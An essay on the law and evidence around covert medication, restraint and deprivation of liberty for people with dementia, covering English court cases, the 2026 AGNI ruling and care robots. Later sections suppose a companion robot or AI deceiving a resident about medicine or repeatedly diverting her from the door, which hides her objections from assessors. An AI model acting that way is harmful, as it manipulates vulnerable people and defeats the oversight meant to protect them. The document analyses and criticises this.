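The person may also have a good reason to refuse. Garratt, Tolton and colleagues (2026), in *Medication refusal in residential aged care homes*, interviewed ten care workers, nine residents and seven relatives in Australia. The care workers mostly mentioned refusals of laxatives and of diuretics, which make people pass more urine. One man sometimes skipped his diuretic before an outing because he didn't want to keep going to the toilet. Another resident refused a tablet from temporary staff because it was someone else's. If the staff had hidden that tablet in custard, the resident could not have caught the mistake.

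Fear of side effects is another common reason for refusing medicine. Earlier studies that Garratt and colleagues cite found that staff had recorded no reason for between 52 and 99 per cent of refusals. The interviews excluded people with severe dementia, so these explanations come from residents who could still give them. Someone who can't explain may also be avoiding a drug that makes her dizzy, but her carer sees only that she pushes the cup away.

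Secrecy also carries risks. The Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Covert administration of medicines*, guidance for NHS staff, warns that a patient may refuse food or drink because she thinks it contains medicine. That could harm a frail person more than missing the drug. She may also stop trusting the carers she needs for washing, dressing and other daily care.

### The procedure in England

The barrister Weereratne (2023) points out in *Covert medication of persons lacking capacity* that the Mental Capacity Act contains no express power to authorise covert medication. Treating an adult without consent is a battery, so carers must rely on the Act's general protection for people who act in the best interests of someone who lacks capacity. Detailed guidance comes from the CQC and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE).

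Suppose Ruth starts pushing away her blood pressure tablet. Under the Specialist Pharmacy Service's guidance, staff should look for a problem with the tablet before considering her mental capacity. The prescriber reviews whether she still needs the tablet. Staff try to find out what is putting her off, which might be its size or the number she has to take, and whether she would accept a liquid or a different drug. If one of these steps solves the problem, staff don't need to give her medicine in secret.

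If she keeps refusing, a competent person assesses whether she can make a decision about this medicine at this time. If she can, her refusal stands, even if it harms her health. Under CQC guidance, covert medication is likely to be appropriate only when three conditions are met:

- she actively refuses the medicine
- she lacks the capacity to understand the consequences of refusing it
- the medicine is essential to her health and wellbeing

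The prescriber then leads a best interests meeting. According to NICE's *Quality statement 6*, care home staff and a pharmacist should attend, along with someone who can convey Ruth's views, such as a relative, a friend or an independent advocate. Any attorney she has appointed for health and welfare should attend too. The group checks whether she has refused the treatment in an advance decision. It considers each medicine separately, so a decision about her blood pressure tablet doesn't cover her sleeping pill. In an emergency, staff, the prescriber and a relative or advocate can decide informally, but they must arrange the full meeting as soon as possible.

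If the people at the meeting can't agree, someone must apply to the Court of Protection. Weereratne advises considering an application even when everyone agrees, for example if the drug could harm the patient or the decision is finely balanced. In XB's case nobody opposed the treatment, but the family wanted an independent decision. The covert medication plan dated from March 2020, but the hearing didn't take place until that December, and the court asked the parties to explain the delay.

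The pharmacist advises how to disguise each medicine. Crushing a tablet designed to work over 24 hours can release the whole dose at once, and milk reduces the absorption of tetracycline antibiotics. Crushing a tablet also often falls outside its licence, so a prescriber has to authorise it.

Staff then follow a written plan at each dose. The prescribing advice body PrescQIPP recommends offering the medicine openly every time and hiding it only after a refusal. Staff should mix the medicine into as little food or drink as possible, so that Ruth is more likely to get the whole dose. NICE adds that staff must make sure nobody else can eat it. Carers record each covert dose and each failed attempt.

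The prescriber and others review the decision regularly, and whenever a dose changes, someone adds a medicine or Ruth regains capacity. When a person's capacity fluctuates, the CQC allows staff to use the covert plan only while the person lacks it. If Ruth is lucid on Tuesday morning and says no, staff can't use Monday's assessment to overrule her.

Norwegian law, as Kirkevold and Engedal described it in 2004, let doctors treat patients without consent in some very special circumstances, but no legislation allowed anyone to conceal a drug in food. English guidance, by contrast, can treat concealment as the least restrictive option. The Norwegian rule had an advantage, because a patient who knows about her treatment can object to it and complain to her family. But carers hid medicine anyway, and the ban may have discouraged them from recording it. The ban can't fully explain the missing records,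 because Treloar and colleagues found similar gaps in England.

### What went wrong for AG

The leading English case about covert medication and dementia began as a dispute about where a woman should live. *AG (by her litigation friend the Official Solicitor) v BMBC & SNH* (2017), a summary by the legal advice service CASCAIDr, describes AG as a 92-year-old with Alzheimer's disease who had been living in squalor without food. After she had a fall and a hospital stay in late 2014, professionals moved her to a care home. The council authorised the home to keep her there for 12 months under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, a scheme for approving such confinement.

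AG usually refused her medicine, and in November 2014 the home decided to hide it when she did. One of the drugs was thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and she could become severely ill without it. Another was promethazine, which has sedative effects, but nobody considered separately whether hiding that drug was justified. The home's manager discussed the covert medication with AG's social worker and with the assessor who advised the council on the confinement. The assessor thought the medication was irrelevant and proposed the maximum confinement of 12 months, without any conditions or provision for review.

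In February 2015 AG's GP prescribed diazepam, a stronger sedative, and staff gave her that in secret too. Apparently nobody told the council or AG's official representative. The secret medication was discovered only after someone challenged her confinement in court to find out whether she could visit the community or go home.

District Judge Bellamy made no formal findings of fact. Everyone in court accepted that the original decision had been necessary and proportionate, and AG seemed to have come to no harm. The failures came afterwards. AG's family, her representative and her social worker had apparently taken no part in the decision, and nobody had reviewed it. A decision to give thyroxine secretly, made for good reason, had in effect become permission to hide sedatives.

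Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Covert medication and deprivation of liberty* quotes District Judge Bellamy's 2016 guidance. Assessors must clearly identify any covert medicine in the deprivation of liberty authorisation. If the authorisation lasts longer than six months, it should provide for regular reviews of the care plan, possibly monthly. The person's representative should take part fully, and any change to covert medicine should trigger a review. A district judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the post argues that carers who ignore the Mental Capacity Act's requirements would have no defence under it against a claim.

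According to Bellamy, covert medication can contribute to a deprivation of liberty. The Specialist Pharmacy Service notes that the Supreme Court redefined that term in June 2026, so this part of his guidance may need reconsidering. He also accepted that covert treatment interferes with the right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. That interference doesn't depend on how deprivation of liberty is defined.

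### How does hidden treatment end?

*Re A* is the clearest warning about starting covert medication without a plan to stop, although it concerned a young woman rather than an older person with dementia. A, who was born in 1998, has a mild learning disability, autism and epilepsy. Her ovaries didn't work normally, and she hadn't gone through puberty. She refused hormone tablets. A judge blamed her mother's influence and moved her to a care home in 2019. In 2020, at hearings that excluded the mother, the same judge authorised covert treatment. Staff offered A a tablet every day and crushed it into her food when she refused it.

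The treatment worked, and A had gone through puberty by the time Mr Justice Poole took over the case in 2022. The remaining benefit of the hormones was protection against later problems such as fractures and heart disease. Poole ruled that the secrecy couldn't continue long term but that stopping it at once would harm her. He told the council and the NHS trust to plan a move to open treatment. They never drew up the plan, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Re A (Covert Medication: Residence)* (2024).

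In March 2024 Poole decided that the covert doses should stop and that A should be told about them and go home. A's doctor had said that telling her would be like deliberately stepping on a landmine. Poole replied that A was likely to find out one day, since one person's mistake would be enough. The council and A's legal representative appealed. Local Government Lawyer's *Council and Official Solicitor fail in appeal over administration of covert medication* reports that the judges found Poole's reasoning coherent and dismissed the appeal.

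Martin (2024), a clinical psychologist who observed a hearing that October, reported that A had been home since July and was taking the hormones by choice. Poole had thought this unlikely. Her case suggests that carers can overestimate the danger of telling the truth, although A was reunited with her mother at about the same time, and nobody can tell which change led her to accept the hormones.

Poole's general lesson was that before anyone starts covert medication, they should ask how and when it will end. For someone with dementia, the answer will often differ from A's. If staff tell Ruth about the tablet in her porridge, she may be horrified, forget, and be horrified again the next time they tell her. A more realistic way to end it is for her prescriber to set a date to review whether the tablet still helps her enough to justify hiding it.

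In *Re AB*, another case from 2016, Mr Justice Mostyn considered a plan that went beyond hiding medicine and would actively deceive a woman with HIV in order to treat her. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deceiving in the name of best interests* recounts that AB contracted the virus in 2000 and willingly accepted treatment until her mental health deteriorated in 2008. Her earlier acceptance was unusually good evidence of what she wanted when she could decide. A had no such history because she had always refused the hormones.

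### Dispensers, serving robots and companions

In all these surveys and court cases, people hid the medicine. None of the studies looked at dispensers or robots, so they don't show whether a machine has ever delivered a hidden dose. The only software they involved was the London search tool, which searches patients' notes for covert medication. Its developers suggest running it continuously to alert a service soon after secret dosing begins.

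An automatic dispenser normally gives medicine openly. It becomes covert if somebody fills it with a sedative and programs it to announce that the pill is a vitamin. But a dispenser could have prevented some of what happened to AG. It could hold a separate authorisation for each drug and dose, and block covert use of any that lacked one. When the GP prescribed diazepam, staff would have found no authorisation for hiding it, and the system could have notified the council and AG's representative the same day.

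If the dispenser locks when an authorisation to hide medicine expires, a missed review could leave someone without her thyroxine. A safer machine would keep offering the tablet openly and alert a nurse that nobody may hide it until the review has taken place.

When a serving robot brings Ruth porridge with a tablet stirred in, the person who stirred it in has hidden the medicine, not the robot. The risk in delivery is that, in a dining room, the robot might stop at the wrong table or Ruth's neighbour might finish the bowl. The robot could check who is sitting there, wait until she has finished and weigh what is left. But half a bowl of porridge doesn't necessarily contain half the dose, which is a good reason to put the medicine in one spoonful instead.

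A feeding robot, like the experimental one that spent a month in a South Korean home, would bring that spoonful to her mouth. A carer who feeds someone can see her grimace at a bitter taste or press her lips together, and can stop to wonder why. A robot that only measures whether the spoon comes back empty would miss these signs, and might keep offering medicine to a woman who has no other way left to refuse it. Until such machines can reliably recognise a refusal, a carer should give any hidden dose by hand.

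A companion robot could give someone medicine covertly without hiding the tablet. Suppose it tells Ruth that the tablet is a sweet from her grandson. She can see what she is swallowing, but she doesn't know it is medicine. The Specialist Pharmacy Service's definition of covert administration includes any medicine the person doesn't know about, so the robot would need the same full authorisation procedure as a carer. It would not need that authorisation to tell her truthfully that the tablet is for her blood pressure. If she knows the tablet is medicine but the robot gives her a false reason for taking it, that belongs to the wider problem of deceiving people with dementia, but it also undermines any consent she gives.

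A best interests meeting can approve a scripted sentence, or the food used to hide a medicine, but it can't approve in advance an excuse that a generative AI chatbot will make up, such as one about a dead husband. If an AI companion talks about medicine at all, it should keep to accurate wording that the prescriber has checked.

Much of the English procedure consists of records, deadlines and warnings, which software handles well. The rest depends on judgement.

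| Step | What a machine could record or enforce | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out why she refuses | Log each refusal and show patterns, such as refusals only on days when she goes out | What the pattern means, after talking to her |
| Reviewing the medicine | Alert the prescriber after repeated refusals | Whether to stop it, change it or try another form |
| Assessing capacity | Block hidden doses until someone enters an assessment for that medicine | Whether she can decide now, with suitable help |
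| Best interests meeting | Check that the required people have taken part | Whether the benefit justifies the secrecy |
| Disguising the medicine | Warn against crushing a slow-release tablet or mixing tetracycline with milk | Which method is safe for this patient |
| Giving each dose | Offer the tablet openly first and record the result | Whether she is refusing, and whether the covert plan applies this morning |
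| Review | End permission to hide the drug on the review date or when the prescription changes | Whether to continue, and how to stop |

These controls could improve on current practice, particularly in homes like those in Norway where most covert dosing went unrecorded. But they could also produce complete paperwork for bad decisions. In the London audit, the researchers counted a completed covert medication form as evidence that staff had met its other requirements. Software would apply the same assumption thousands of times a day, because it can check that a daughter's name is in the right box but not whether anyone listened to her.

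The main obstacle to automation is the requirement in the row about giving each dose. As with Ruth's walk, carers must reasonably believe, when they act, that she lacks capacity. If a robot brings her medicated porridge at eight o'clock with no carer present, nobody has formed a belief about her capacity at that time. The staff have only an assessment from an earlier day, which may be enough for a woman whose advanced dementia no longer varies, but not for Ruth.

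The robot could instead bring plain porridge with the tablet beside it, tell her what the tablet is for and record her answer. If she refuses, it calls a nurse, who talks to her and decides whether the covert plan applies that morning. If it does, the nurse mixes the medicine into the porridge herself. This would save the home very little staff time.

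## When do locks, trackers, alarms and robots amount to restraint?

When Ruth sets off for her evening walk, she can see and argue with an aide who blocks the doorway, but if a lock closes whenever her wristband comes near, she may think the door has stuck. English law treats both as restraint. Under section 6 of the Mental Capacity Act, restraint means using or threatening force to make a person do something she resists, or restricting her liberty of movement, whether or not she resists.

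Carers may restrain someone who lacks capacity only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to that person, and only in proportion to how likely and how serious the harm is. A staff shortage is not enough. If the restrictions go far enough, they become a deprivation of liberty, which needs separate authorisation. The UK Supreme Court changed that boundary in June 2026, and much now depends on whether the person objects. This is a problem for robots sold to calm people, because someone who has been calmed may be less likely to object.

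### Five kinds of restraint

Restraint can be sorted by the means that carers use:

- physical: holding, blocking or moving someone by bodily force
- mechanical: a device on or beside the body, such as a belt, a bed rail or a chair with a fixed tray
- chemical: medicine given to control behaviour instead of treating an illness
- environmental: limits on the space itself, such as a locked door or a walking frame left out of reach
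- electronic: tags, sensors or software that someone uses to limit movement

Electronic restraint overlaps with the other four kinds. The same device can restrain one resident and give another more freedom, depending on what happens after it sends a signal. A lock may close, an aide may arrive (as with the bedroom radar that summons a night aide), or the person may lie still because the noise frightens her.

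| Device | Closest kind | When it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Bed alarm | Electronic | Staff answer it by putting her back to bed, or she stays still to keep it quiet |
| Door sensor | Electronic | The alert brings someone who turns her back, but not someone who fetches her coat |
| GPS tracker | Electronic | Someone uses her position to cut her walk short |
| Geofenced lock, which closes when a tag nears a set boundary | Environmental and electronic | It closes and she can't open it |
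| Robot parked across a doorway | Environmental, or physical if it pushes back | She can't get past it |
| Lifting robot | Physical or mechanical | It moves her against her will, or leaves her in a sling or seat she can't get out of |
| Redirecting voice | Unsettled | Arguably, when it deceives her or distracts her until she gives up |

A voice that redirects Ruth, keeping her talking until she forgets her walk, can be covert control, but it's less clear whether it is also restraint. The Act's phrase about restricting liberty of movement is wide enough to cover it, though its drafters were thinking of people physically holding someone or locking them in. A carer who changes the subject once is plainly not restraining anyone, but software that does it every evening to keep her in looks much more like restraint.

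### What restraint and bed alarms do to falls

Staff usually restrain older people to stop them falling, and the evidence that this works is poor. In 1992 Tinetti, Liu and Ginter reported on 397 residents of American nursing facilities who could move about and wore no restraints at the start. Staff restrained 122 of them at some point in the following year. Of those 122, 17 per cent had a serious injury from a fall, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. Staff presumably chose people they already thought likely to fall, so the restraints may not explain the whole gap. But restraint can clearly do harm. People who sit belted into a chair all day lose strength in their legs, and someone who climbs over a bed rail falls further than someone who rolls out of bed. Between 1985 and 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration received 531 reports of deaths among patients trapped in or strangled by hospital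 beds and their rails.

A German trial published by Köpke and colleagues in 2012 gives better evidence because it randomised homes. Of 36 nursing homes with 3,771 residents, half received training and materials based on a guideline against physical restraint. Six months later, 22.6 per cent of residents in those homes were in restraints, compared with 29.1 per cent in the others. Falls and fractures didn't differ significantly. Some individuals may still be safer with a rail, but the results suggest that homes use more restraint than they need.

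Bed alarms seem a kinder substitute because they leave the person free to get up. Shorr, Chandler and colleagues tested them in a cluster-randomised trial, reported in 2012, which randomised whole nursing units instead of individual patients. It covered 16 units and 27,672 inpatients in one American hospital. Nurses on half the units got training and technical support for an alarm system. Nurses on the other units could use alarms, but nobody encouraged them to.

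The encouragement increased alarm use. Intervention units used alarms on about 64 of every 1,000 patient-days, compared with about 2 of every 1,000 on the other units. Fall rates didn't improve. The ratio comparing the two groups was 1.09 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.85 to 1.53), which is consistent with no effect or a modest effect in either direction. Injuries from falls were no less common, and staff physically restrained no fewer patients, so the alarms weren't replacing belts and rails.

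Even on the intervention units, alarms covered only about 6 per cent of patient-days. The trial therefore tested a policy of promoting alarms, and it can't rule out a benefit for a few carefully chosen patients. It also took place in a general hospital, where patients are acutely ill and in unfamiliar beds. Sahota and colleagues (2014) came closer to testing the device itself. They randomised 1,839 older patients in an English hospital to care with or without bed and chair sensors linked to nurses' pagers, and they too found no clear reduction in falls.

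An alarm gives a nurse a few seconds' warning, so if she is two rooms away with another patient, she arrives after the fall. A faster robot might prevent the fall, but only if it could steady someone already falling, which no robot in homes today can do.

### What trackers and sensors do to freedom

Sensors have worked better where somebody is close enough to respond. In a trial published in 2009, Rowe and colleagues gave some family carers a system that alerted them when a relative with dementia left bed at night. Over a year, these relatives were 85 per cent less likely than those in the comparison group to be injured at night or leave home unattended. Only 53 households took part and such events are rare, so a few more or fewer incidents would change the figure considerably.

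In the largest trial, a British study called ATTILA published in 2021, Gathercole and colleagues randomised 495 people with dementia living at home to either a full package of assistive technology and telecare or a basic one of devices such as smoke alarms and pendants. After two years, the full package hadn't significantly delayed the move into residential care. The mixture of devices varied from person to person, so the trial is weak evidence about any single sensor. But it weakens the common sales argument that more monitoring will keep people at home for longer.

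Neither trial was designed to find out whether people could move about more freely. The evidence on that comes from smaller and weaker studies. Pot, Willemse and Horjus lent GPS trackers to people in the early stages of dementia and their carers for three months, and reported in 2012 on 28 of the people with dementia. Almost half felt freer and less worried when out alone, and just over a quarter went out by themselves more often. The study had no control group, and people who agree to carry a tracker are likely to be those who want to go out, but it did address freedom of movement.

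Care homes can use the same technology to let residents go outside. Wigg, a sociologist, compared two American facilities in 2010. One kept residents behind locked doors. In the other, motion detectors alerted staff when a resident went outside, so that someone could join her. The motion detectors restricted residents much less than the locks did, but only because the second facility had staff free to walk with them.

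Niemeijer and colleagues spent time with residents in Dutch care whose electronic tags gave them access to more of the building and grounds. Some residents explored, while others got lost or retreated to places they already knew. Some resisted the tags because they felt marked out by them, disliked being watched or missed the company of the staff who used to accompany them. A resident like Ruth may find it intrusive to be followed by an aide one day and enjoy the company on another.

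A tracker can be less restrictive than a locked door, but only if someone unlocks the door because of it. A home that adds trackers and keeps its doors locked imposes both restrictions on its residents.

### The old test for a deprivation of liberty

Until June 2026, English law applied a simple test to people in Ruth's position. A majority of the Supreme Court set this "acid test" in *Cheshire West* in 2014. A person was confined if she was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. If she also lacked the capacity to decide where to live, courts treated her as unable to validly consent to the confinement, so she was deprived of her liberty. Lady Hale wrote in the leading judgment that "a gilded cage is still a cage", and the person's happiness made no difference.

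People who met the test gained safeguards. The International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people* lists two independent assessors, an appointed representative and a route to the Court of Protection. But applications in England rose from under 14,000 in the year before the ruling to more than 330,000 in 2023–24, and councils couldn't keep up. Many people waited months for assessments that were meant to protect them immediately.

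### What the Supreme Court changed

The new case began when Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to revise a code of practice so that people who lacked capacity could still consent to their confinement through their wishes and feelings, provided these went beyond acquiescence. The Attorney General for Northern Ireland asked the Supreme Court whether that would be lawful. Seven judges unanimously said yes, overruling *Cheshire West* to do so. Lawyers now call the judgment AGNI, and the UK Supreme Court's official summary of it is *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026).

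Courts must look at the person's concrete situation and weigh many factors, none of which decides the matter alone:

- the type, duration and effects of the restrictions, and how staff apply them
- how normal the living arrangements are
- what the restrictions are for
- whether the person objects
- how close her situation comes to the plainest case, a prisoner in a cell

Supervision and control still count, but they no longer settle the question.

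The judges also separated consent from capacity. Someone who can't weigh up the arguments for and against living in a care home may still know that she lives there and be able to show whether she is happy about it. If she is happy, that can amount to valid consent, in which case she isn't deprived of her liberty. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (2026), a barristers' summary, quotes a passage on unspoken consent: if a resident of a secure home understands her situation and has a realistic opportunity to object but doesn't, others can treat her as having tacitly agreed. Nobody may infer consent where there is serious doubt about what she feels.

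The judges called it a "fairly limited" restriction to lock a care home's doors so that people who can't look after themselves don't wander into the street. On that reasoning, a geofenced lock on Ruth's front door would probably not amount to a deprivation of liberty by itself. It would still be restraint, so staff would need to show that it was necessary and proportionate.

Restrictions in a person's own home have to be more severe than elsewhere to count as a deprivation of liberty. The judges gave the example of restraint, medication and seclusion combined. Most arrangements in which families install door sensors and cameras now look unlikely to qualify. But the judges still saw risks in private homes. In a passage that Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* reproduces, they listed electronic monitoring alongside sedatives and restraint devices as measures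 that carers could overuse, misuse or abuse.

The judges also thought that compliance may carry less weight if the person is taking medicine that could suppress her objections, but they didn't treat every sedated person as unable to consent. One of the women in *Cheshire West*, known as MEG, took tranquillisers, and the judges still thought she was happy enough where she lived to have consented. Nobody had given her the drugs to stop her forming a view, and the drugs didn't seem to have had that effect.

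The judges held that someone who can't express any view, in words or by her behaviour, has no physical liberty for anyone to take away. Article 5 therefore doesn't cover people whose dementia is this advanced, although they are the least able to complain.

### The case for the change, and the charities' reply

The government had asked for most of this. The Attorney General wanted only a wider idea of consent, but the UK's Health Secretary joined the case to argue that the acid test itself was wrong. The judges agreed that the European Court of Human Rights had never used the test, and said it had caused practical difficulties and unjust costs. They also argued that respect means listening to people who can communicate how they feel about their home, even though others can't. Assessing someone who is visibly content can itself be intrusive, and the law had required it hundreds of thousands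 of times a year.

Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society, which intervened in the case, called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". They said it removed independent checks, advocacy and automatic access to legal aid, and would make abuse easier to miss, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. Their barrister, Oliver Lewis, told the International Bar Association that staff might misread people who don't speak, and that someone who depends on her carers may be afraid to tell them she is unhappy. Wells (2026) wrote in *The Discipline of Reasons* that the court had arguably permitted a breach of Magna Carta's guarantee against detention outside the law.

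The judges answered part of this by saying it would be a mistake to stretch the meaning of detention just to secure regular reviews, since other laws also protect people in care. That is a persuasive reading of Article 5. But the charities' practical point still holds, because reviews under the Care Act and inspections by the regulator don't give Ruth a representative whose job is to take her complaint to a judge.

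Care England's *Deprivation of liberty* reports the position of the regulator, the Care Quality Commission, that the new idea of consent applies only to whether someone is deprived of liberty. It doesn't change how providers must obtain consent to care and treatment, so a resident's contentment with her tracker doesn't count as consent to wear it.

### How much now turns on objection

The clearest reported case of an objecting older person concerns a man in his seventies with dementia. Kitzinger (2026) watched the hearing on 1 July and describes it in *Objections (and breached conditions) after AGNI*. The man couldn't leave his nursing home without support and hadn't been out since Christmas. He said that being kept in "wears me down". The home blamed staff shortages, but also said that staff offered him outings two or three times a week and he declined. The judge wondered aloud whether staff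 kept offering the same café.

The council suggested that the man might no longer be deprived of his liberty, describing him as "a settled resident" and pointing to an absence of routine coercion. District Judge Glassbrook disagreed. His provisional view was that if there are objections, there is, on the face of it, a deprivation of liberty. He hadn't yet heard full argument, so the case doesn't settle the question. He was more worried that nobody had produced the log he ordered in April, in which the home was to record every outing it offered and how the man responded.

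In August, another district judge, District Judge Clarke, made a final decision that a man with a brain injury was deprived of his liberty. He lived behind locked doors, with hourly checks and almost constant supervision. According to *When compliance is not consent* (Maier, 2026), he had resisted care in the past, wanted to go home, and was taking lorazepam, a sedative. The judge thought that even if he now seemed to agree, the drug's effects would probably make that consent invalid.

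Two rulings about younger people show how hard it can be to decide whether safety measures amount to restraint. In one, the Court of Protection's *Oxfordshire County Council v P* (2026), a woman in her twenties with a learning disability lived in supported housing with locked outside doors, window restrictors, and sensors on the front door and the bedroom doors. She told different people that she wanted to live with her grandmother, her parents or her advocate. Judge Owens found too much doubt to infer that she consented, and thought it very likely that she was confined.

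AR, a 25-year-old man with a learning disability and autism, lived under restrictions at least as heavy. Mental Health Law Online's *Re AR (Whether restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty)* lists 24-hour one-to-one support, locked doors, a locked garden gate, and staff who physically redirected him. Judge Burrows found no deprivation of liberty. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) reports that the judge stressed AR would need close supervision wherever he lived, and that objection and consent, neither of which AR had clearly expressed, "matter profoundly".

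39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) notes that the Oxfordshire ruling is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's view of MEG, whose restrictions looked heavier. In a later case about a woman who kept objecting to her care home, Judge Tindal placed the earlier rulings on a spectrum. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the 'necessary element' of coercion* (2026) quotes him putting strong objectors at one end, people who seem settled at the other, and those whose objections come and go in between.

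A person's objection to their care can matter more than where they live. A young woman known as BW rents her own flat and holds the key, yet she protests about her care as loudly as she can. The Open Justice Court of Protection's *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (2026) quotes Judge Hilder calling her case "the very exemplar" of why the state must provide safeguards. By contrast, the Open Justice Court of Protection's *Considering 'deprivation of liberty' in a family home setting after AGNI* (2026) describes a young woman under constant supervision, with cameras, in an annex to her family's house. The judge found no deprivation of liberty, partly because the woman didn't object.

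### When a machine soothes the objection away

None of these cases involved a robot or a conversational AI, so the next point is an inference from them. If a person's objection brings in an assessor, a system that soothes or distracts that person can prevent the objection that would have led to a review.

Suppose Ruth goes to the door at six, says she has to fetch the children and tries the handle. Her companion robot asks about her wedding photographs, and twenty minutes later she has forgotten the door. This happens on 25 evenings in a month. Staff never see her try to leave, so they describe her as settled in the care notes. An assessor who visits at eleven in the morning finds her cheerful, reads the notes and concludes that she consents to living there. Nobody has lied to the assessor, and the home may not know that its notes leave out her attempts to leave.

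A sedative could produce the same set of notes, and both the Supreme Court and District Judge Clarke treated sedatives as a reason for caution. In its guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), the Department of Health and Social Care tells assessors to watch for sedating medicine, fear of consequences, perceived pressure and the feeling of being a burden. The list isn't exhaustive, and distraction by software belongs on it.

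A fair reply is that good carers distract people too, and a resident who seems happy looking at photographs all evening may simply be happy. It is also unclear whether Ruth's errand is an objection to the home, since she wants her children and might say the same in the house where she raised them. Treating every redirected conversation as a suppressed protest would bring back much of the bureaucracy that the court wanted to end.

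But an aide who has steered Ruth away from the door 25 times will remember it and will probably tell an assessor who asks, whereas software may keep no record that anyone reads. The department's guidance also counts attempts to leave as a possible form of objection, whatever the reason for them, and asks assessors to consider how the person behaved before. They can't do that if each attempt now ends as soon as the person touches the door handle.

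The judges' remarks about MEG's tranquillisers suggest asking whether anyone used the system to stop the person objecting, and whether it had that effect. A robot that a daughter bought for company wasn't used for that purpose, but one with a setting called "exit diversion" would be. The second question needs evidence, which homes may already have from times when a robot was charging or broken. If Ruth stands at the door whenever hers is away for repair, her calm on other evenings is weak evidence that she wants to live there.

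A home that uses such a system should therefore record what the person said and did before the machine intervened, and show that record to whoever assesses her. If the system has redirected her from the door most evenings, her consent is in serious doubt, and under the Supreme Court's own rule nobody should infer it. The department already advises staff to refer people who fluctuate between seeming content and seeming to object. Ruth would meet that description if anyone could see both her apparent contentment and her apparent objections.

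Maier, who represents people in care, raises a related worry about residents who stop resisting because they are tired or because going along makes the day easier. This problem existed before software, but software could make it much more common and much harder to notice.

### Rules that don't wait for an objection

In the United States, federal rules protect nursing home residents from restraints that staff use for discipline or convenience and that no medical symptom requires. The definition of a physical restraint covers only something attached or next to the resident's body that she can't easily remove and that restricts her movement. But in guidance for inspectors introduced in 2017, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which oversees the homes, recognised that position-change alarms can have the same effect. These pads, mats, clips and beams sound when someone starts to get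 up, and a resident may be afraid to move because the noise would embarrass her or disturb other people. The guidance leaves out alarms on doors and lifts that warn of unsafe wandering.

The American approach works well for a frightened resident because it is based on how the device affects her and doesn't require her to protest. It works less well for Ruth, because a pleasant voice doesn't frighten her and isn't attached to anything.

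Australia has wider rules, which it carried over into the Aged Care Act 2024 when the Act took effect in November 2025. They cover chemical, environmental, mechanical and physical restraint, and seclusion. They have no separate category for electronic restraint, so a geofenced lock would count as environmental restraint, and a tracker might not count until somebody acted on its data. Providers may use a restrictive practice only as a last resort to prevent harm, after trying alternatives. They must choose the least restrictive form for the shortest time, record it in a behaviour support plan, monitor its effects, and get informed consent from the resident or someone entitled to decide for them.

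This would have helped the man who hadn't been out since Christmas, since the home would have owed him a plan whether or not he complained. The weakness is that several of the Australian definitions depend on whether staff mainly intend to influence the person's behaviour. A provider could say that its robot is there for company, which would be true on most days.

Dutch law comes closest to solving the problem that arises when a person does not object. The Care and Compulsion Act (*Wet zorg en dwang*) has applied to people with dementia and people with intellectual disabilities since January 2020. It defines involuntary care mainly as care that the person or their representative resists, and its categories include supervision as well as restrictions on movement. Staff may use such care only to prevent serious harm. They must first follow a step-by-step plan that requires them to look for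 alternatives, consult colleagues from other disciplines and set an end date. To extend the care, they must involve people from outside the care team.

Three measures require those steps for someone who can't decide for herself, even if her representative agrees and she doesn't resist: restricting her freedom of movement, locking her in, and departing from professional guidelines to give her medicine that affects her behaviour or movement. Dutch staff would therefore have to review the lock on Ruth's door even if she had never tried to leave. They would also have to review the robot if they accept that it keeps her indoors, but not if they call it supervision, since she doesn't resist it.

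## May a robot deceive a person with dementia?

When Ruth stands at the door at dusk, her robot can ask about her wedding photographs without telling her anything false. If it says instead that her sister has already collected the children, it tells her something false, though she may be just as calm afterwards. Human carers say such things every day. When they do so for the person's own comfort or safety, it is usually called a therapeutic lie.

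Robots complicate the old argument about these lies, because the deception can come from different places:

- Designers may give a robot looks or behaviour that suggest life or feeling. Paro, a furry robot modelled on a baby harp seal, blinks, moves its tail and cries for attention.
- A robot may state a falsehood, like the one about Ruth's sister. Somebody scripted that sentence, or installed a language model that could make it up.
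- Staff may use a robot to mislead. At one Swedish care home, they gently toss a robot cat into a resident's lap so that it seems to have come to her.

One product can do more than one of these. The South Korean doll has a grandchild's face, and it also makes a false statement about a feeling when it tells its owner it waited for her all day.

### The argument over robot animals

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow objected to robot pets in 2002. He argued that people benefit much from such a pet only if they mistake it, consciously or not, for a real animal. Sharkey and Wood, in *The Paro seal robot*, quote him as saying that this requires "sentimentality of a morally deplorable sort". Sparrow thought that we each have a weak duty to see the world accurately, and that designers act wrongly when they encourage us to neglect it. In 2006 he and Linda Sparrow applied the argument to aged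 care. They also feared that robots would take away human company, since even a floor-cleaning robot could deprive a resident of her chat with the cleaner.

It is odd to expect someone with dementia to fulfill a duty to see accurately, because she can't be at fault for failing to do what her illness prevents. The objection is stronger against the people who design the robot and give it to her.

Sharkey and Wood doubted that a person must be deluded to enjoy a robot. People plead with their cars and scold their computers without believing that either is alive. Sharkey had watched a man with dementia enjoy Paro and talk about pets he had owned. The man also told the seal that whoever made it was very clever. Paro whirrs and needs recharging, and its European distributors train buyers to present it as a "seal robot". Sharkey and Wood accepted that some deception remains, and that relatives might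 find the sight of someone blowing kisses to a machine demeaning. They thought the likely benefits justified those risks for the time being.

They could also point to evidence against the Sparrows' fear about company. In a randomised trial with 40 residents of a retirement home, Robinson and colleagues found that loneliness fell among those who joined group sessions with Paro, compared with those offered activities such as bingo and crafts. An activities organiser led the sessions, so the trial didn't test what happens when staff leave a resident alone with the seal.

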